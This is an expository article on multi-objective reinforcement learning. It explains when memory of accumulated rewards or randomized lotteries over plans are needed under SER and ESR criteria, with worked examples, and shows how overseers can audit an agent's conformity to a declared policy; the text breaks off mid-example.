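# History-dependent and randomized policies in multi-goal agents, and how they can be audited

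## What is a multi-goal agent, and what kinds of policy can it follow?

A multi-goal agent is a decision-making system, usually software, that pursues several goals at once and has to trade them off. For example, a traffic controller may have to keep both delays and pollution low, and a program that operates a reservoir's gates has to serve irrigation, flood safety and hydropower. The field that studies such agents is called multi-objective decision-making, or *multi-objective reinforcement learning* when the agent learns by trial and error.

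An agent with a single goal can usually do best by taking a fixed action in each situation. If it has several goals, the best plan may require it to remember what it has already obtained, or to choose partly at random. Both memory and randomness make the agent harder for an outsider to predict and check.

### States, rewards and utility

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the process moves from its current state to a new one, with known probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. An agent with one goal maximizes the expected sum of its rewards. In tasks without a fixed end, a reward that arrives t steps from now is usually multiplied by γ^t, where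 the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines a multi-objective MDP as an ordinary MDP except that the reward is a vector, with one number for each goal. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses journey planning as one of its introductory examples. Suppose a commuter wants a trip that is both short and cheap. A bus to the station takes 10 minutes and costs 2 euros, so its reward is (−10, −2). The train then takes 20 minutes and costs 4 euros, so its reward is (−20, −4). The *return vector*, written G, is the sum of the reward vectors over one run, which here is (−30, −6). Cycling all the way gives G = (−45, 0).

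The train is faster and the bicycle is cheaper, so the return vectors alone do not determine which trip is better. A *utility function* u makes the trips comparable by turning a vector of results into one number to be maximized. If the commuter values a minute at 0.20 euros, the train trip has utility 0.2 × (−30) − 6 = −12 and the bicycle trip has −9, so the bicycle is better. At 0.50 euros a minute, the utilities are −21 and −22.50, so the train is better.

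Both of these utility functions are linear, meaning they are weighted sums of the results, but many preferences are not. A commuter with a strict starting time may lose little from the 35th minute of travel but a great deal from the 41st. An agent that should treat its goals evenly may value a result by its worst-served goal, using u(x, y) = min(x, y). The ordinary MDP is the special case with one goal and a u that returns its input unchanged (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024, *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

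### Four kinds of policy

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it can face. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, call it a *strategy*. Policies differ in how much of the past they use and in whether they involve any randomness.

Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, describe a commuter who can cycle to work or try for a train during a strike. If the train fails to come, the commuter faces the same choice again, and the state holds no count of the failed attempts. The commuter could follow any of these policies:

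| | Deterministic | Randomized |
|---|---|---|
| **Memoryless** | Always try for the train | Before every attempt, toss a coin between train and bicycle |
| **History-dependent** | Try for the train twice, then cycle | After two failed attempts, toss a coin between a third attempt and the bicycle |

A history is the full sequence of states and actions up to the present. A history-dependent randomized policy, the most general kind, assigns a probability to each available action for every history. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the other classes as special cases of this one. A policy is memoryless if the probabilities depend only on the current state, and deterministic if it gives one action probability 1 after every history. In tasks with a fixed number of steps, a memoryless policy may also depend on the step number,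 because the number of steps left can affect which action is best even for an agent with one goal.

A history-dependent policy can use only part of the history. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011), which studies agents that care about both the average and the spread of their rewards, defines a class of policies that depend on the current state and the sum of the rewards so far. For multi-goal agents, the most important form of memory is a running total like this for each goal.

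A policy can also use chance in different ways. An agent using *step-by-step randomization* makes a new random draw at each decision. An agent using a *one-time lottery* draws once at the start to pick a deterministic policy, then follows it to the end. For example, the commuter might toss a coin at breakfast to choose between "always try for the train" and "try twice, then cycle". Game theorists call these behavioral and mixed strategies, respectively, and by Kuhn's theorem each can reproduce the other in an MDP.

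The equivalence can require infinite memory. Main and Randour point out that a lottery that reproduces a coin toss at every step of an endless process must range over uncountably many deterministic policies, infinitely many of which need infinite memory. Limiting the lottery to a short list of plans therefore restricts how the agent can use chance, but makes the policy easier to write down.

### The utility of the average and the average utility

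A policy in an uncertain world produces a different return vector on different runs, so a designer has to decide how to combine averaging with the utility function. There are two standard criteria. *Scalarized expected return* (SER) averages the return vectors and then applies the utility function. *Expected scalarized return* (ESR) applies the utility function to each run and then averages:

SER = u(E[G])

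ESR = E[u(G)]

Averaging before or after applying the utility function can lead to opposite decisions. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, simplified here to a single payment, the agent chooses between a gamble that yields (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal chance and a sure result of (1, 1). Utility is the product of the two numbers. The gamble's average result is (1.5, 1.5), so its SER is 2.25, and the gamble is better than the sure result, whose SER is 1. But every run of the gamble has a product of 0, so its ESR is 0, and the sure result is better because its ESR is 1.

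SER suits a policy that runs many times for the same beneficiary, when good runs can make up for bad ones. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. ESR suits cases where each run matters by itself, such as a patient's only course of treatment. If a medical policy gives one patient full relief with severe side effects, and gives the next patient no relief and no side effects, it may look excellent on average but be bad for both patients.

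The same task can call for either criterion. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible about starting times, early days make up for late ones and SER is appropriate. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter needs ESR. The roads and timetables are identical in both cases, so the right criterion can't be worked out from the environment alone, and somebody has to state it.

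Some problems do not fit either criterion alone. Mertens and colleagues modeled the monthly schedule of three employees who handle toxic substances, where harm can come from a single day's dose, a month's total or the long-run average. The agent trained for ESR rotated the staff and kept everyone's monthly dose near the threshold. The agent trained for SER protected two employees at the expense of the least experienced one. Some of this difference may be due to the learning algorithms, since each criterion had its own, and each experiment used only three random seeds. The case for combining the criteria does not depend on these results. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form that applies one function to each run, averages the results over runs, and applies a second function to the averages. SER and ESR are the special cases in which one of the two functions is linear.

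### Why a weighted sum needs neither memory nor chance

If the utility function is linear, the choice between SER and ESR disappears, and so does any need for an elaborate policy. Let w be the list of weights and w · x the weighted sum of the entries of x. Write r_t for the reward vector at step t. A weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, and the same holds for averages, so

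u(E[G]) = w · E[Σ γ^t r_t] = E[Σ γ^t (w · r_t)] = E[u(G)].

The two ends of the chain are SER and ESR, so they are equal. The expression E[Σ γ^t (w · r_t)] is the objective of an ordinary MDP with the same states, actions and probabilities as the original problem, but with the single number w · r_t as the reward at each step. The designer can therefore weight each reward as it arrives.

An agent in an ordinary MDP needs no memory because its rewards add up. The reward it has already collected stays the same whatever it does next, so that amount cannot change which option is best. The reward it can still collect depends on the current state and its future actions, not on how it reached that state. Randomizing does not help either, because the value of a random choice between actions is a weighted average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

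This reasoning rests on a theorem that *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) cites from a standard textbook: a finite MDP with discounted rewards always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. Roijers and colleagues extend the theorem to several goals in a corollary. If a list of deterministic memoryless policies contains a best one of that kind for every choice of weights, the list is still sufficient when the agent may also use history-dependent and randomized policies. Their proof covers discounted tasks that never end. Kim and colleagues make the same reduction to a single reward for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the policy may depend on the step number.

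The result still allows an agent with a linear utility to choose randomly between equally good actions, since it can do so without doing any worse. The result assumes that the agent observes the current state in full, because an agent with a partial view may need memory to work out which state it is in.

The derivation fails at its first step when the utility is nonlinear. Suppose the utility of a reward is the smaller of its two numbers, and an agent receives (3, 0) and then (0, 3). Each reward has utility 0, so any weighted sum of their utilities is also 0, but the total reward, (3, 3), has utility 3.

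### A two-step example

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) study this situation using a small problem with two goals and two steps.

- In the first step the agent has no real choice. It receives (4, 0) or (0, 4), each with probability 1/2, and arrives at the same state in either case.
- In the second step the agent picks one of two actions. One yields (4, 0) for certain and the other yields (0, 4) for certain. The run then ends.
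- The utility of a run is the smaller of the two totals.

The agent makes one decision, so two numbers describe any policy it could follow. Let p be the probability that it picks the (4, 0) action after a first reward of (4, 0), and q the probability that it picks the same action after a first reward of (0, 4). The possible policies form a square with p on one axis and q on the other. The four corners are the deterministic policies. The memoryless policies lie on the diagonal p = q, where the first reward doesn't affect the choice. The two corners on this diagonal, always picking (4, 0) and always picking (0, 4), are the only policies that are both deterministic and memoryless.

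The square illustrates Kuhn's theorem. An agent can follow the policy (p, q) by drawing one of the four corners at the start. It draws "always (4, 0)" with probability pq, "always (0, 4)" with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), "repeat the first reward" with probability p(1 − q), and "pick the other reward" with probability (1 − p)q. After either first reward, each action then has the same probability as under (p, q).

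If the utility were a weighted sum, the two deterministic, memoryless policies would be enough. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the (4, 0) action adds 2.8 to the utility and the (0, 4) action adds 1.2, whatever the first reward was. When the utility is the smaller of the two totals, the amount an action adds depends on the first reward. The agent then needs memory under ESR, but under SER it can toss a coin instead.

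### Conformity and correctness

An overseer is anyone who has to check the agent from outside. The overseer has two separate properties to check. *Conformity* means that the agent did what its declared policy prescribes, and *correctness* means that the declared policy is the best one for the stated goals.

Suppose a developer declares the policy "always pick (4, 0)" for the two-step example. If the agent picks (4, 0) in all of a hundred logged runs, the log is evidence that it follows the policy, and equally good evidence whether the policy is good or poor. An agent that picks (0, 4) in one of the runs has departed from the policy, even if that run ends with a higher utility than (4, 0) would have given.

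To check whether an agent followed its declared policy, an overseer needs the policy and a record of what happened. How much the record must include depends on the kind of policy. If the policy is deterministic and memoryless, one state and the action taken in it can be enough to show that the agent broke it. If the policy is history-dependent, the overseer also needs to know what happened before that state. If the policy is randomized, a single action rarely proves whether the agent followed it, because the policy permits several.

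An auditor can, in principle, check whether a declared policy is correct without a record of any run, by comparing it with every alternative. This requires a model of the environment, the utility function and the criterion. Without the criterion, the check is impossible. For example, in the choice between the gamble and the sure (1, 1), always gambling is correct under SER and incorrect under ESR, even though the environment and the utility function are the same.

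## When must the agent remember what it has already obtained?

An agent needs to remember its past rewards if the best next action depends on how much it has already obtained and the current state does not show that amount. Under ESR, the two-step example meets both conditions.

As before, p and q are the probabilities of picking the (4, 0) action after a first reward of (4, 0) and of (0, 4), respectively. If the second reward differs from the first, the run ends with (4, 4) and has utility 4. If the two rewards are the same, the run ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8) and has utility 0. Each first reward has probability 1/2, so

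ESR = 4 × [½(1 − p) + ½q] = 2(1 − p + q).

The best policy has p = 0 and q = 1. The agent always picks the reward it did not get first, which gives a utility of 4 in every run. A memoryless policy has p = q, so it makes the wrong choice in half of the runs and its ESR is 2. Vamplew and Foale point out that this holds for random choices as well as fixed ones.

An agent with memory gains nothing by randomizing. The formula is linear in p and q, so no point inside the square of policies does better than the best corner, and the corners are the deterministic policies.

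Whether the agent should choose a balanced or an unbalanced reward can depend on what it has already obtained. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, utility is again the smaller total, and the agent chooses between (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already obtained (5, 0), the totals would be (9, 4) or (5, 5), so (0, 5) is better. If it has obtained (3, 3), the totals would be (7, 7) or (3, 8), so (4, 4) is better.

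### Why ordinary planning fails

Most planning methods for ordinary MDPs use the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over actions a of E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. Because rewards add up, a planner can start at the end of the task and work backward, without considering how the agent reached s.

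With a nonlinear utility function, the utility of a total is not the sum of the utilities of its parts. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) give the example of an agent whose utility is the product of two totals. The agent can follow a plan that yields (1, 1) or one that yields (10, 0). Based on future rewards alone, the first plan has utility 1 and the second has utility 0. But if the agent already has (0, 10), the first plan leads to (1, 11), which has utility 11, and the second leads to (10, 10), which has utility 100. So no single number V(s) assigned to the current state can rank the two plans correctly for every possible past.

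### Building the augmented state

Adding the accumulated reward to the state solves this problem. The agent starts with a vector c of zeros, one for each goal. After receiving the reward r_t at step t, it replaces c with c + γ^t r_t. It then bases its next action on the *augmented state* (s, c) instead of s alone.

If later rewards count for less, the agent also needs to know how many steps have passed. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the total at step 0 but only about 3.5 at step 10. In a task with a fixed number of steps, the agent needs the step number even without discounting.

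Peng and colleagues proved that a version of the Bellman equation holds for these larger states. Let V(s, c, k) be the best expected utility when the agent is in state s with accumulated reward c and has k of its T steps left. Then

V(s, c, 0) = u(c)

V(s, c, k) = max over actions a of E[V(s′, c + γ^(T−k) r, k − 1)].

The first line assigns the utility when the run ends. In the second line, the reward changes c but adds nothing directly to V. The result is an ordinary single-reward MDP in which the reward is zero until the run ends, when the agent receives u(c). Peng and colleagues assume that the state and action determine the reward. If the reward is random, the expectation must also be taken over the reward.

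In the two-step example, the state at the second step splits into two augmented states, one with c = (4, 0) and one with c = (0, 4). With c = (4, 0), the two actions lead to totals of (8, 0) and (4, 4), so the best utility is 4. By symmetry, the best utility with c = (0, 4) is also 4, so the value at the start, which is the average of the two, is 4.

Since this is an ordinary MDP, an ESR agent can act optimally with a deterministic policy that uses the state, the accumulated reward and the step number, but it needs to observe its rewards, including after deployment.

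If a policy already uses the state, step number and accumulated reward, the rest of the history cannot improve its ESR. A lemma in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) shows why for a single reward. Given any history-dependent policy, we can group all histories that share these three values and replace the policy's action probabilities in each group with their average. The new policy produces the same distribution of returns, and ESR depends only on that distribution. The same averaging works for a vector of rewards.

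An agent that receives utility only at the end of a run has little to guide its learning before then. Kim and colleagues therefore spread the utility over the run. In a task without discounting, they give the agent a training signal of u(c + r) − u(c) at each step, which is how much the latest reward r raises the utility of the total so far, c. These signals add up to the utility of the whole run, apart from a constant. In the two-step example, the balancing agent receives 0 after the first reward and 4 after the second.

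### When the agent can do without memory

Vamplew and Foale note that the agent does not need to remember its accumulated reward if that amount is always the same when it reaches a given state. This holds when rewards arrive only on the step that ends the run, since the total is zero at every decision. They also list fully deterministic environments, where the agent's plan fixes in advance what it will have obtained at each point, although some learning algorithms still use the total there to compare actions.

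Even in a deterministic environment, the agent may need to keep track of the time step. In another example from Peng and colleagues, a taxi starts in neighborhood A with three steps left. A ride in A yields (1, 0), a ride in B yields (0, 1), and driving from A to B yields nothing. To finish with (1, 1), the taxi must give a ride in A, drive to B and give a ride there. It takes two different actions in A, so it must know whether it is at the first step or the second.

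In a task without a fixed end, a memoryless policy has no clock. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that Douglas J. White published in 1982 to show what this can cost. There is one state, with three actions that yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and the task goes on forever. With γ = 0.9, always choosing the third action gives a return of (10, 10). Alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both goals. More generally, alternating gives

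(3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²)),

which beats (1/(1 − γ), 1/(1 − γ)) on both goals whenever γ is above 0.5. The agent only needs to remember which action it took last.

White also proposed a way to compute all Pareto-optimal results by working backward and keeping a set of vectors for each state instead of one number. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, showed that this method can produce results that no deterministic memoryless policy achieves. The counterexample has two states, two actions and three decisions. White's method gives 13 vectors, but a search of all 64 deterministic memoryless policies finds only six Pareto-optimal ones. To achieve some of the others, the agent must choose its third action based on which state it was in at the second decision. Mifrani proved that the method is correct if policies may depend on past states. It is also correct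 in deterministic environments and in tasks with at most two decisions.

Whether a policy counts as memoryless depends partly on how the designer defines the state, because, as Mertens and colleagues observe, memory can always be included in the state. Peng and colleagues used a game in which an agent gathers resources and tries to avoid damage from enemies. The state lists the resources the agent has collected, so the agent can see its progress on that goal. The state does not include the damage the agent has taken, so the agent needs a separate record of it.

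### Expected and actual rewards under SER

Under SER, utility depends on averages over many runs, so an agent that corrects for luck in each run can do worse than one that doesn't. Suppose the two-step example has a third action that yields (3, 3). Under ESR, the agent should still balance its first reward, which gives a utility of 4 in every run, while choosing (3, 3) gives 3. Under SER, it should always choose (3, 3). The first reward averages (2, 2), so the average total is (5, 5) and the utility is 5. Balancing gives an average total of (4, 4) and a utility of 4.

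For this reason, Vamplew and Foale recommend that an agent learning a deterministic policy under SER with random rewards add up the expected reward of each step it has taken, not the reward it actually received. In the example, the agent would record (2, 2) after either first reward and would correctly choose (3, 3).

This record can also discard useful information. Without the third action, a deterministic agent that records (2, 2) in both cases must make the same choice every time. Its average total is (6, 2) or (2, 6), so its SER is 2. An agent that remembers the actual first reward can use it like a coin toss, making the choice that balances it and reaching an SER of 4.

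If the transitions are random, a record of the current run may not be enough to find the best policy. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows this with a problem called Space Traders. A ship must fly to another planet and back. On each leg it can take a slow route that always succeeds, a faster route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The aim is to minimize the average time, provided that at least 88% of missions succeed.

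The best deterministic policy is to fly out by the faster route and return by the slow one. It succeeds in 90% of missions and takes 14.5 time units on average. But a learner that compares actions at the far planet chooses the faster route home, because that route succeeds 90% of the time and so meets the 88% threshold. It then has to take the slow route out to keep the overall success rate above the threshold. This policy also succeeds in 90% of missions, but it takes 19.9 units. The learner goes wrong because it ignores the ships that never reached the planet, which count toward the average but don't appear in the record of a ship that did arrive.

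In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) trained a learner on this problem 20 times. The learner, which tracks expected past rewards, found the best policy once. When they gradually reduced the learning rate to limit the effect of noise, it settled on the 19.9-unit policy in all 20 runs. When they also added a penalty for failed missions, it found the best policy every time. But with the penalty and a constant learning rate, it never found the best policy in 20 runs on a variant with one more state on the faster route. Another version, which also estimated the results of runs that missed the current state, found the best policy in 15 of 20 runs on the original problem. The best deterministic policy in Space Traders is memoryless, so the agent needs this extra information only while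 learning the policy.

### How large the memory can become

The accumulated reward can take many values. Suppose an agent has three goals and 30 steps, and each reward is a whole number from 0 to 10 for each goal. Without discounting, each total lies between 0 and 300, so there are up to

301³ = 27,270,901

accumulated-reward vectors for each state of the environment. A fourth goal would raise the limit to about 8.2 billion. A planner that stores a separate action for each step has to cover up to 192 million combinations of step and total for each environment state, even with three goals. These are upper limits, and many problems can reach only some of the totals.

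Mertens and colleagues modeled a work schedule with three employees over 30 days, which gives three goals and 30 steps. The environment has only six states, one for each way to assign three people to three tasks. But the daily doses of toxic material include random noise and are not whole numbers, so there is no finite list of possible totals. Discounting causes a similar problem, because it makes the totals fractional even when the rewards are whole numbers.

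An agent that stores full histories would usually have to distinguish more possibilities than one that stores only its accumulated reward. Six states over 30 days allow about 2 × 10²³ sequences. The accumulated reward compresses these histories, but the number of possible totals still grows exponentially with the number of goals.

### Approximating the best policy

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes exact optimization as intractable for one common fairness measure, Nash social welfare, which is the product or geometric mean of the totals. Peng and colleagues therefore developed an approximate method, *Reward-Aware Value Iteration* (RAVI). It works as follows:

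- Choose a spacing α and lay a grid over the possible accumulated rewards.
- For zero steps left, set the value of each grid point to its utility.
- For one step left, try every action in every state and at every grid point. Add the action's reward to the total, round each entry down to the grid, and look up the value already computed for the result. Store the best action.
- Repeat for two steps left, then three, until the grid covers the whole task.

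Each rounding lowers each total by less than α. Over T steps and d goals, the errors therefore add up to less than Tdα. The method requires a smooth utility function, meaning that for any tolerated loss ε there is a distance δ such that totals less than δ apart differ in utility by less than ε. Setting α = δ/(Td) keeps the rounding error below δ. Peng and colleagues proved that with this spacing, the policy comes within ε of the best possible ESR. They give a running time of order

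|S|² |A| (dT²/δ)^d,

where |S| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of actions. The time grows only with the square of the number of states, but it is exponential in the number of goals.

The guarantee can require a very fine grid. In the problem with three goals and 30 steps, if utility is the smallest total, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points out of 300 requires a spacing of 10/(30 × 3), or one ninth of a point. That gives about 2,700 values for each goal and almost 20 billion vectors, far more than the 27 million that an exact calculation needs with whole-number rewards. The bound is more useful when totals are fractional and an exact table is impossible. The proof does not cover utility functions with a sudden threshold, where a tiny rounding error can change the utility by a large amount.

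Peng and colleagues tested RAVI with much coarser grids than the proof requires, on a simulated taxi that serves between two and five queues of passengers over 100 steps. With five queues and the geometric mean as the utility, RAVI scored 2.31. The best alternative, a learning algorithm that also takes past rewards into account, scored 1.18, and a policy based on fixed weights scored 0. With two queues and utility set by the worst-served queue, however, RAVI scored 3.00, while a policy that switched between queues at fixed intervals scored 4.07. RAVI's policy was therefore not optimal in that case, since an optimal policy would have scored at least 4.07.

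All of these test environments were deterministic, so an agent could have carried out the best plan by keeping track of only the time. The experiments therefore measure how well RAVI plans, not how much an agent gains by remembering random rewards.

### Learning from data and remembering past allocations

Kim and colleagues trained agents on fixed datasets, with the accumulated reward as part of the state. In one test, a taxi served two groups of passengers. The agents were compared in the same state at step 25, after the taxi had served the first group three times. The ESR agent switched to the second group, while the SER agent continued with the first. Over 100 runs, the ESR agent consistently served both groups within each run.

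This approach needs more varied data. A dataset may cover every location and action but contain few cases in which the taxi reached a location after serving only one group. Kim and colleagues' method keeps the agent close to situations that appear in the data, so these gaps limit the agent's performance.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem in which fairness depends on past allocations. A shop bakes one doughnut at each step and has five customers, each of whom is at the counter with some probability. The server picks one customer, and the doughnut is wasted if that customer is absent. The state records only who is at the counter, but the fair choice also depends on how many doughnuts each customer has already received, so it can differ even when the same two customers are waiting.

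The server's score at each step is the sum of log(n + 1) over the customers, where n is the number of doughnuts a customer has received so far. An extra doughnut therefore raises the score most if it goes to the customer who has had the fewest. The score counts at every step, not only at the end, so it also matters how long a customer waits. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of two countries that each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. If one country gets all of its doses in the first two months, the final totals are equal but the other country has had to wait.

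The FairQCM algorithm trains the server by adding the five counts to the state and generating extra training examples. Giving a customer a doughnut raises that customer's count by one, whatever the counts were before, so one real step shows what would have happened with many other sets of counts. FairQCM achieved higher fairness scores than an agent that stored the same counts but learned only from real steps, and higher scores than a neural network that had to learn what to remember.

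The counts stay finite in a run of 100 steps, but they can grow without limit in an endless process. Alamdari and colleagues proved that a finite memory can track how well each person has been doing only if the measure takes finitely many values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute it from the history. An unlimited count fails the first condition. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older allocations less weight, which keeps the record within fixed bounds however long the process runs. This also changes what the agent treats as fair, since a customer who missed out long ago gradually loses any claim to compensation.

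## When does tossing a coin do better than any fixed plan?

Under SER, an agent can gain by tossing a coin if the best average result lies between the averages of its fixed plans. In the two-step example, let m be the overall probability that the agent picks the (4, 0) action in the second step. Since each first reward has probability 1/2, m = ½p + ½q. The first reward averages (2, 2) and the second averages (4m, 4 − 4m), so

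SER = min(2 + 4m, 6 − 4m).

The maximum is 4, at m = ½. A deterministic memoryless agent has m = 0 or m = 1, so its average total is (2, 6) or (6, 2) and its utility is only 2. A memoryless agent that tosses a fair coin has m = ½ and reaches 4. So does every other policy with p + q = 1, including two deterministic policies that use memory:

| Policy | Average total | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
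| Always pick (4, 0) | (6, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Toss a fair coin | (4, 4) | 4 | 2 |
| Pick the other reward | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Repeat the first reward | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 |

Under SER, balancing the first reward scores the same as repeating it, even though repeating it leaves every run with a utility of 0. Tossing a coin leaves half of the runs with a utility of 0, so it is a good choice only if the goal is a good average across runs.

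Memory can replace the coin here because the first reward is random. If it were always (2, 2), the agent would have nothing useful to remember. Every fixed plan would then have a utility of 2, and the agent could reach 4 only by tossing a coin.

### Points and the lines between them

Each policy's average return vector is a point, with one coordinate for each goal. Suppose two policies have averages x and y. A lottery that draws the first with probability α and the second with probability 1 − α has the average

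αx + (1 − α)y.

As α goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight line from y to x. Lotteries over three policies fill a triangle. Lotteries over a larger set of policies fill the *convex hull* of their points, the smallest region that contains all the points and every straight line between them.

In the two-step example, the coin's average (4, 4) is the midpoint of the line from (6, 2) to (2, 6). Suppose the agent has a third action that yields (1, 1). Always choosing it gives an average total of (3, 3), which is the best result of any deterministic memoryless policy but falls short of the line. If the third action instead yields (3, 3), as in the earlier example, tossing a coin does not help, because always choosing that action gives an average total of (5, 5), which is beyond the line.

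The shape of the utility function also matters. A linear function always has a maximum at a corner of the convex hull, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. A function is *concave* if the utility of a mixture is never below the average utility of its parts:

u(αx + (1 − α)y) ≥ αu(x) + (1 − α)u(y).

The smaller of two totals is concave, so its maximum can lie between the corners. If the inequality always runs the other way, the function is *convex* and tossing a coin cannot do better than the best fixed plan. For example, an agent whose utility is the larger of the two average totals gets 6 from either fixed plan in the two-step example, but only 4 from the coin.

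Under ESR, a lottery cannot do better than the best plan in it, because its utility is the average of its plans' ESRs. Whether an agent can rationally prefer a lottery to every plan in it is a separate question.

Limits on averages can have the same effect as a concave utility. In a *constrained MDP*, the agent maximizes the average of one reward while keeping the averages of other quantities within set limits. Roijers and colleagues point out that a policy that breaks a limit is worse than any policy that meets them all, whatever their rewards. A limit can cut through the convex hull between two corners, so that the best permitted point lies on the line between them.

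### A commuter with two requirements

The commuter described by Main and Randour faces limits of this kind. Each attempt to take the train costs 5 minutes and succeeds with probability 1/4. After a successful attempt, the train ride takes another 5 minutes. Cycling takes 30 minutes, however many attempts have failed. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 minutes more than 90% of the time, with an average journey of less than 27 minutes.

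A commuter who always tries for the train needs four attempts on average, so the average journey is 4 × 5 + 5 = 25 minutes. Cycling after n failed attempts replaces an expected 25 further minutes with 30. The commuter reaches that point with probability (3/4)^n, so the average becomes

25 + 5 × (3/4)^n.

After two failed attempts, the bicycle still gets the commuter to work in exactly 40 minutes. After three, it is too slow.

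| Plan | Arrives within 40 minutes | Average journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle at once | 100% | 30 |
| Try once, then cycle | 100% | 28.8 |
| Try twice, then cycle | 100% | 27.8 |
| Try three times, then cycle | 57.8% | 27.1 |
| Try four times, then cycle | 68.4% | 26.6 |
| Always try for the train | 86.7% | 25 |

Every other deterministic plan makes five or more attempts before cycling, and none of them is on time more often than the plan of always trying for the train. The three plans that meet the 90% requirement all average more than 27 minutes, so no deterministic plan meets both requirements.

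A lottery between "always try for the train" and "try twice, then cycle" meets the requirements. If the two plans are equally likely, the commuter is on time 93.3% of the time and the journey averages 26.4 minutes. The lottery works as long as the probability of drawing the train plan is between about 29% and 75%. *A Single Dice Roll to Satisfy All Goals* (Main and Randour, 2024) uses a stricter version, in which the commuter must be on time at least 95% of the time. Drawing the train plan with probability 1/3 meets it, with 95.6% of arrivals on time and an average journey of 26.9 minutes.

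The two plans agree on the first two attempts, so the commuter can wait until both attempts have failed before tossing the coin, instead of tossing it at breakfast. The commuter then tosses it once and sticks with the result.

This policy uses both memory and chance. A memoryless commuter, who chooses with the same odds before every attempt, cannot meet the requirements. To bring the average below 27 minutes, this commuter must choose the train with probability greater than 6/7, and is then on time less than 87% of the time. Because the odds are the same on the fourth attempt as on the first, the commuter sometimes chooses the bicycle when there is too little time left to cycle.

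### How many plans a lottery needs

The commuter's lottery contains only two plans, and Main and Randour proved that a short list is enough in general. Suppose there are d payoffs, each a number that depends on the whole run, and every policy has a finite expected value for each payoff. Then a one-time lottery over at most d + 1 deterministic policies can exactly match the expected payoffs of any policy. A lottery over at most d deterministic policies can do at least as well on every payoff.

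The theorem covers discounted totals, long-run averages and the probability of any event, such as arriving on time. It also covers agents that see only part of the state. If some expected payoffs are well defined but infinite, a finite lottery can come as close as desired to any result but may not match it exactly. The theorem does not apply if a payoff has no well-defined expected value, which can happen when an undiscounted total may reach either plus or minus infinity.

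The proof first treats a randomized policy as a random choice among deterministic policies. The agent can draw all the random numbers it might need before it starts, then follow a deterministic policy. The randomized policy's average payoff vector, q, is therefore an average of the payoff vectors of deterministic policies, possibly infinitely many.

Finite lotteries can get as close as desired to q. If they could not, q would lie some distance outside the convex hull of the deterministic policies' payoffs. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there would then be weights w for which w · q is greater than w · x for every deterministic policy's payoff vector x. But w · q is an average of these values w · x, so it cannot exceed all of them.

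q could still lie on an edge that the finite lotteries approach but never reach. To rule this out, Main and Randour choose weights under which no policy beats q, and keep only the policies that tie with it. The payoffs of these policies lie in a space with one fewer dimension. They repeat this step until q is in the interior of the remaining set, where getting arbitrarily close is enough. This takes at most d rounds.

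By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a mixture of at most d + 1 points of the set, so a lottery over plans with d payoffs never needs more than d + 1 plans. If it contains more, the agent can shift probability among them without changing the average payoffs until one plan's probability reaches zero. With two payoffs, three plans are enough because every point in a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. Raising all the payoffs by the same amount until the point reaches the edge of the region gives a result at least as good that needs only d plans. With two payoffs, the point then lies on a line between two plans.

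The theorem limits the number of plans but not their complexity. Each plan may need a large memory, or even an infinite one in some problems with partial observation.

### Strictly ranked goals

Some agents rank policies *lexicographically*: they compare policies on the most important goal and use the next goal only to break ties. Main and Randour proved that if all expected payoffs are finite, such an agent does not need to randomize, because for every randomized policy some deterministic policy ranks at least as high. A randomized policy is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic policies, so its expected payoff vector is an average of theirs. If every policy in the lottery ranked below the lottery itself, their average would too, which is impossible because that average is the lottery's payoff vector. Main and Randour's proof about finite lotteries uses this result to ensure that some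 deterministic policies remain after each round.

The result can fail if payoffs are infinite. Suppose an agent collects one point for each step it waits, and its first priority is to leave eventually. If it leaves after n steps, it achieves the first goal and collects n points. If it never leaves, it collects infinitely many points but fails its first goal. But suppose it leaves after 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. It is then certain to leave, and its expected number of points is

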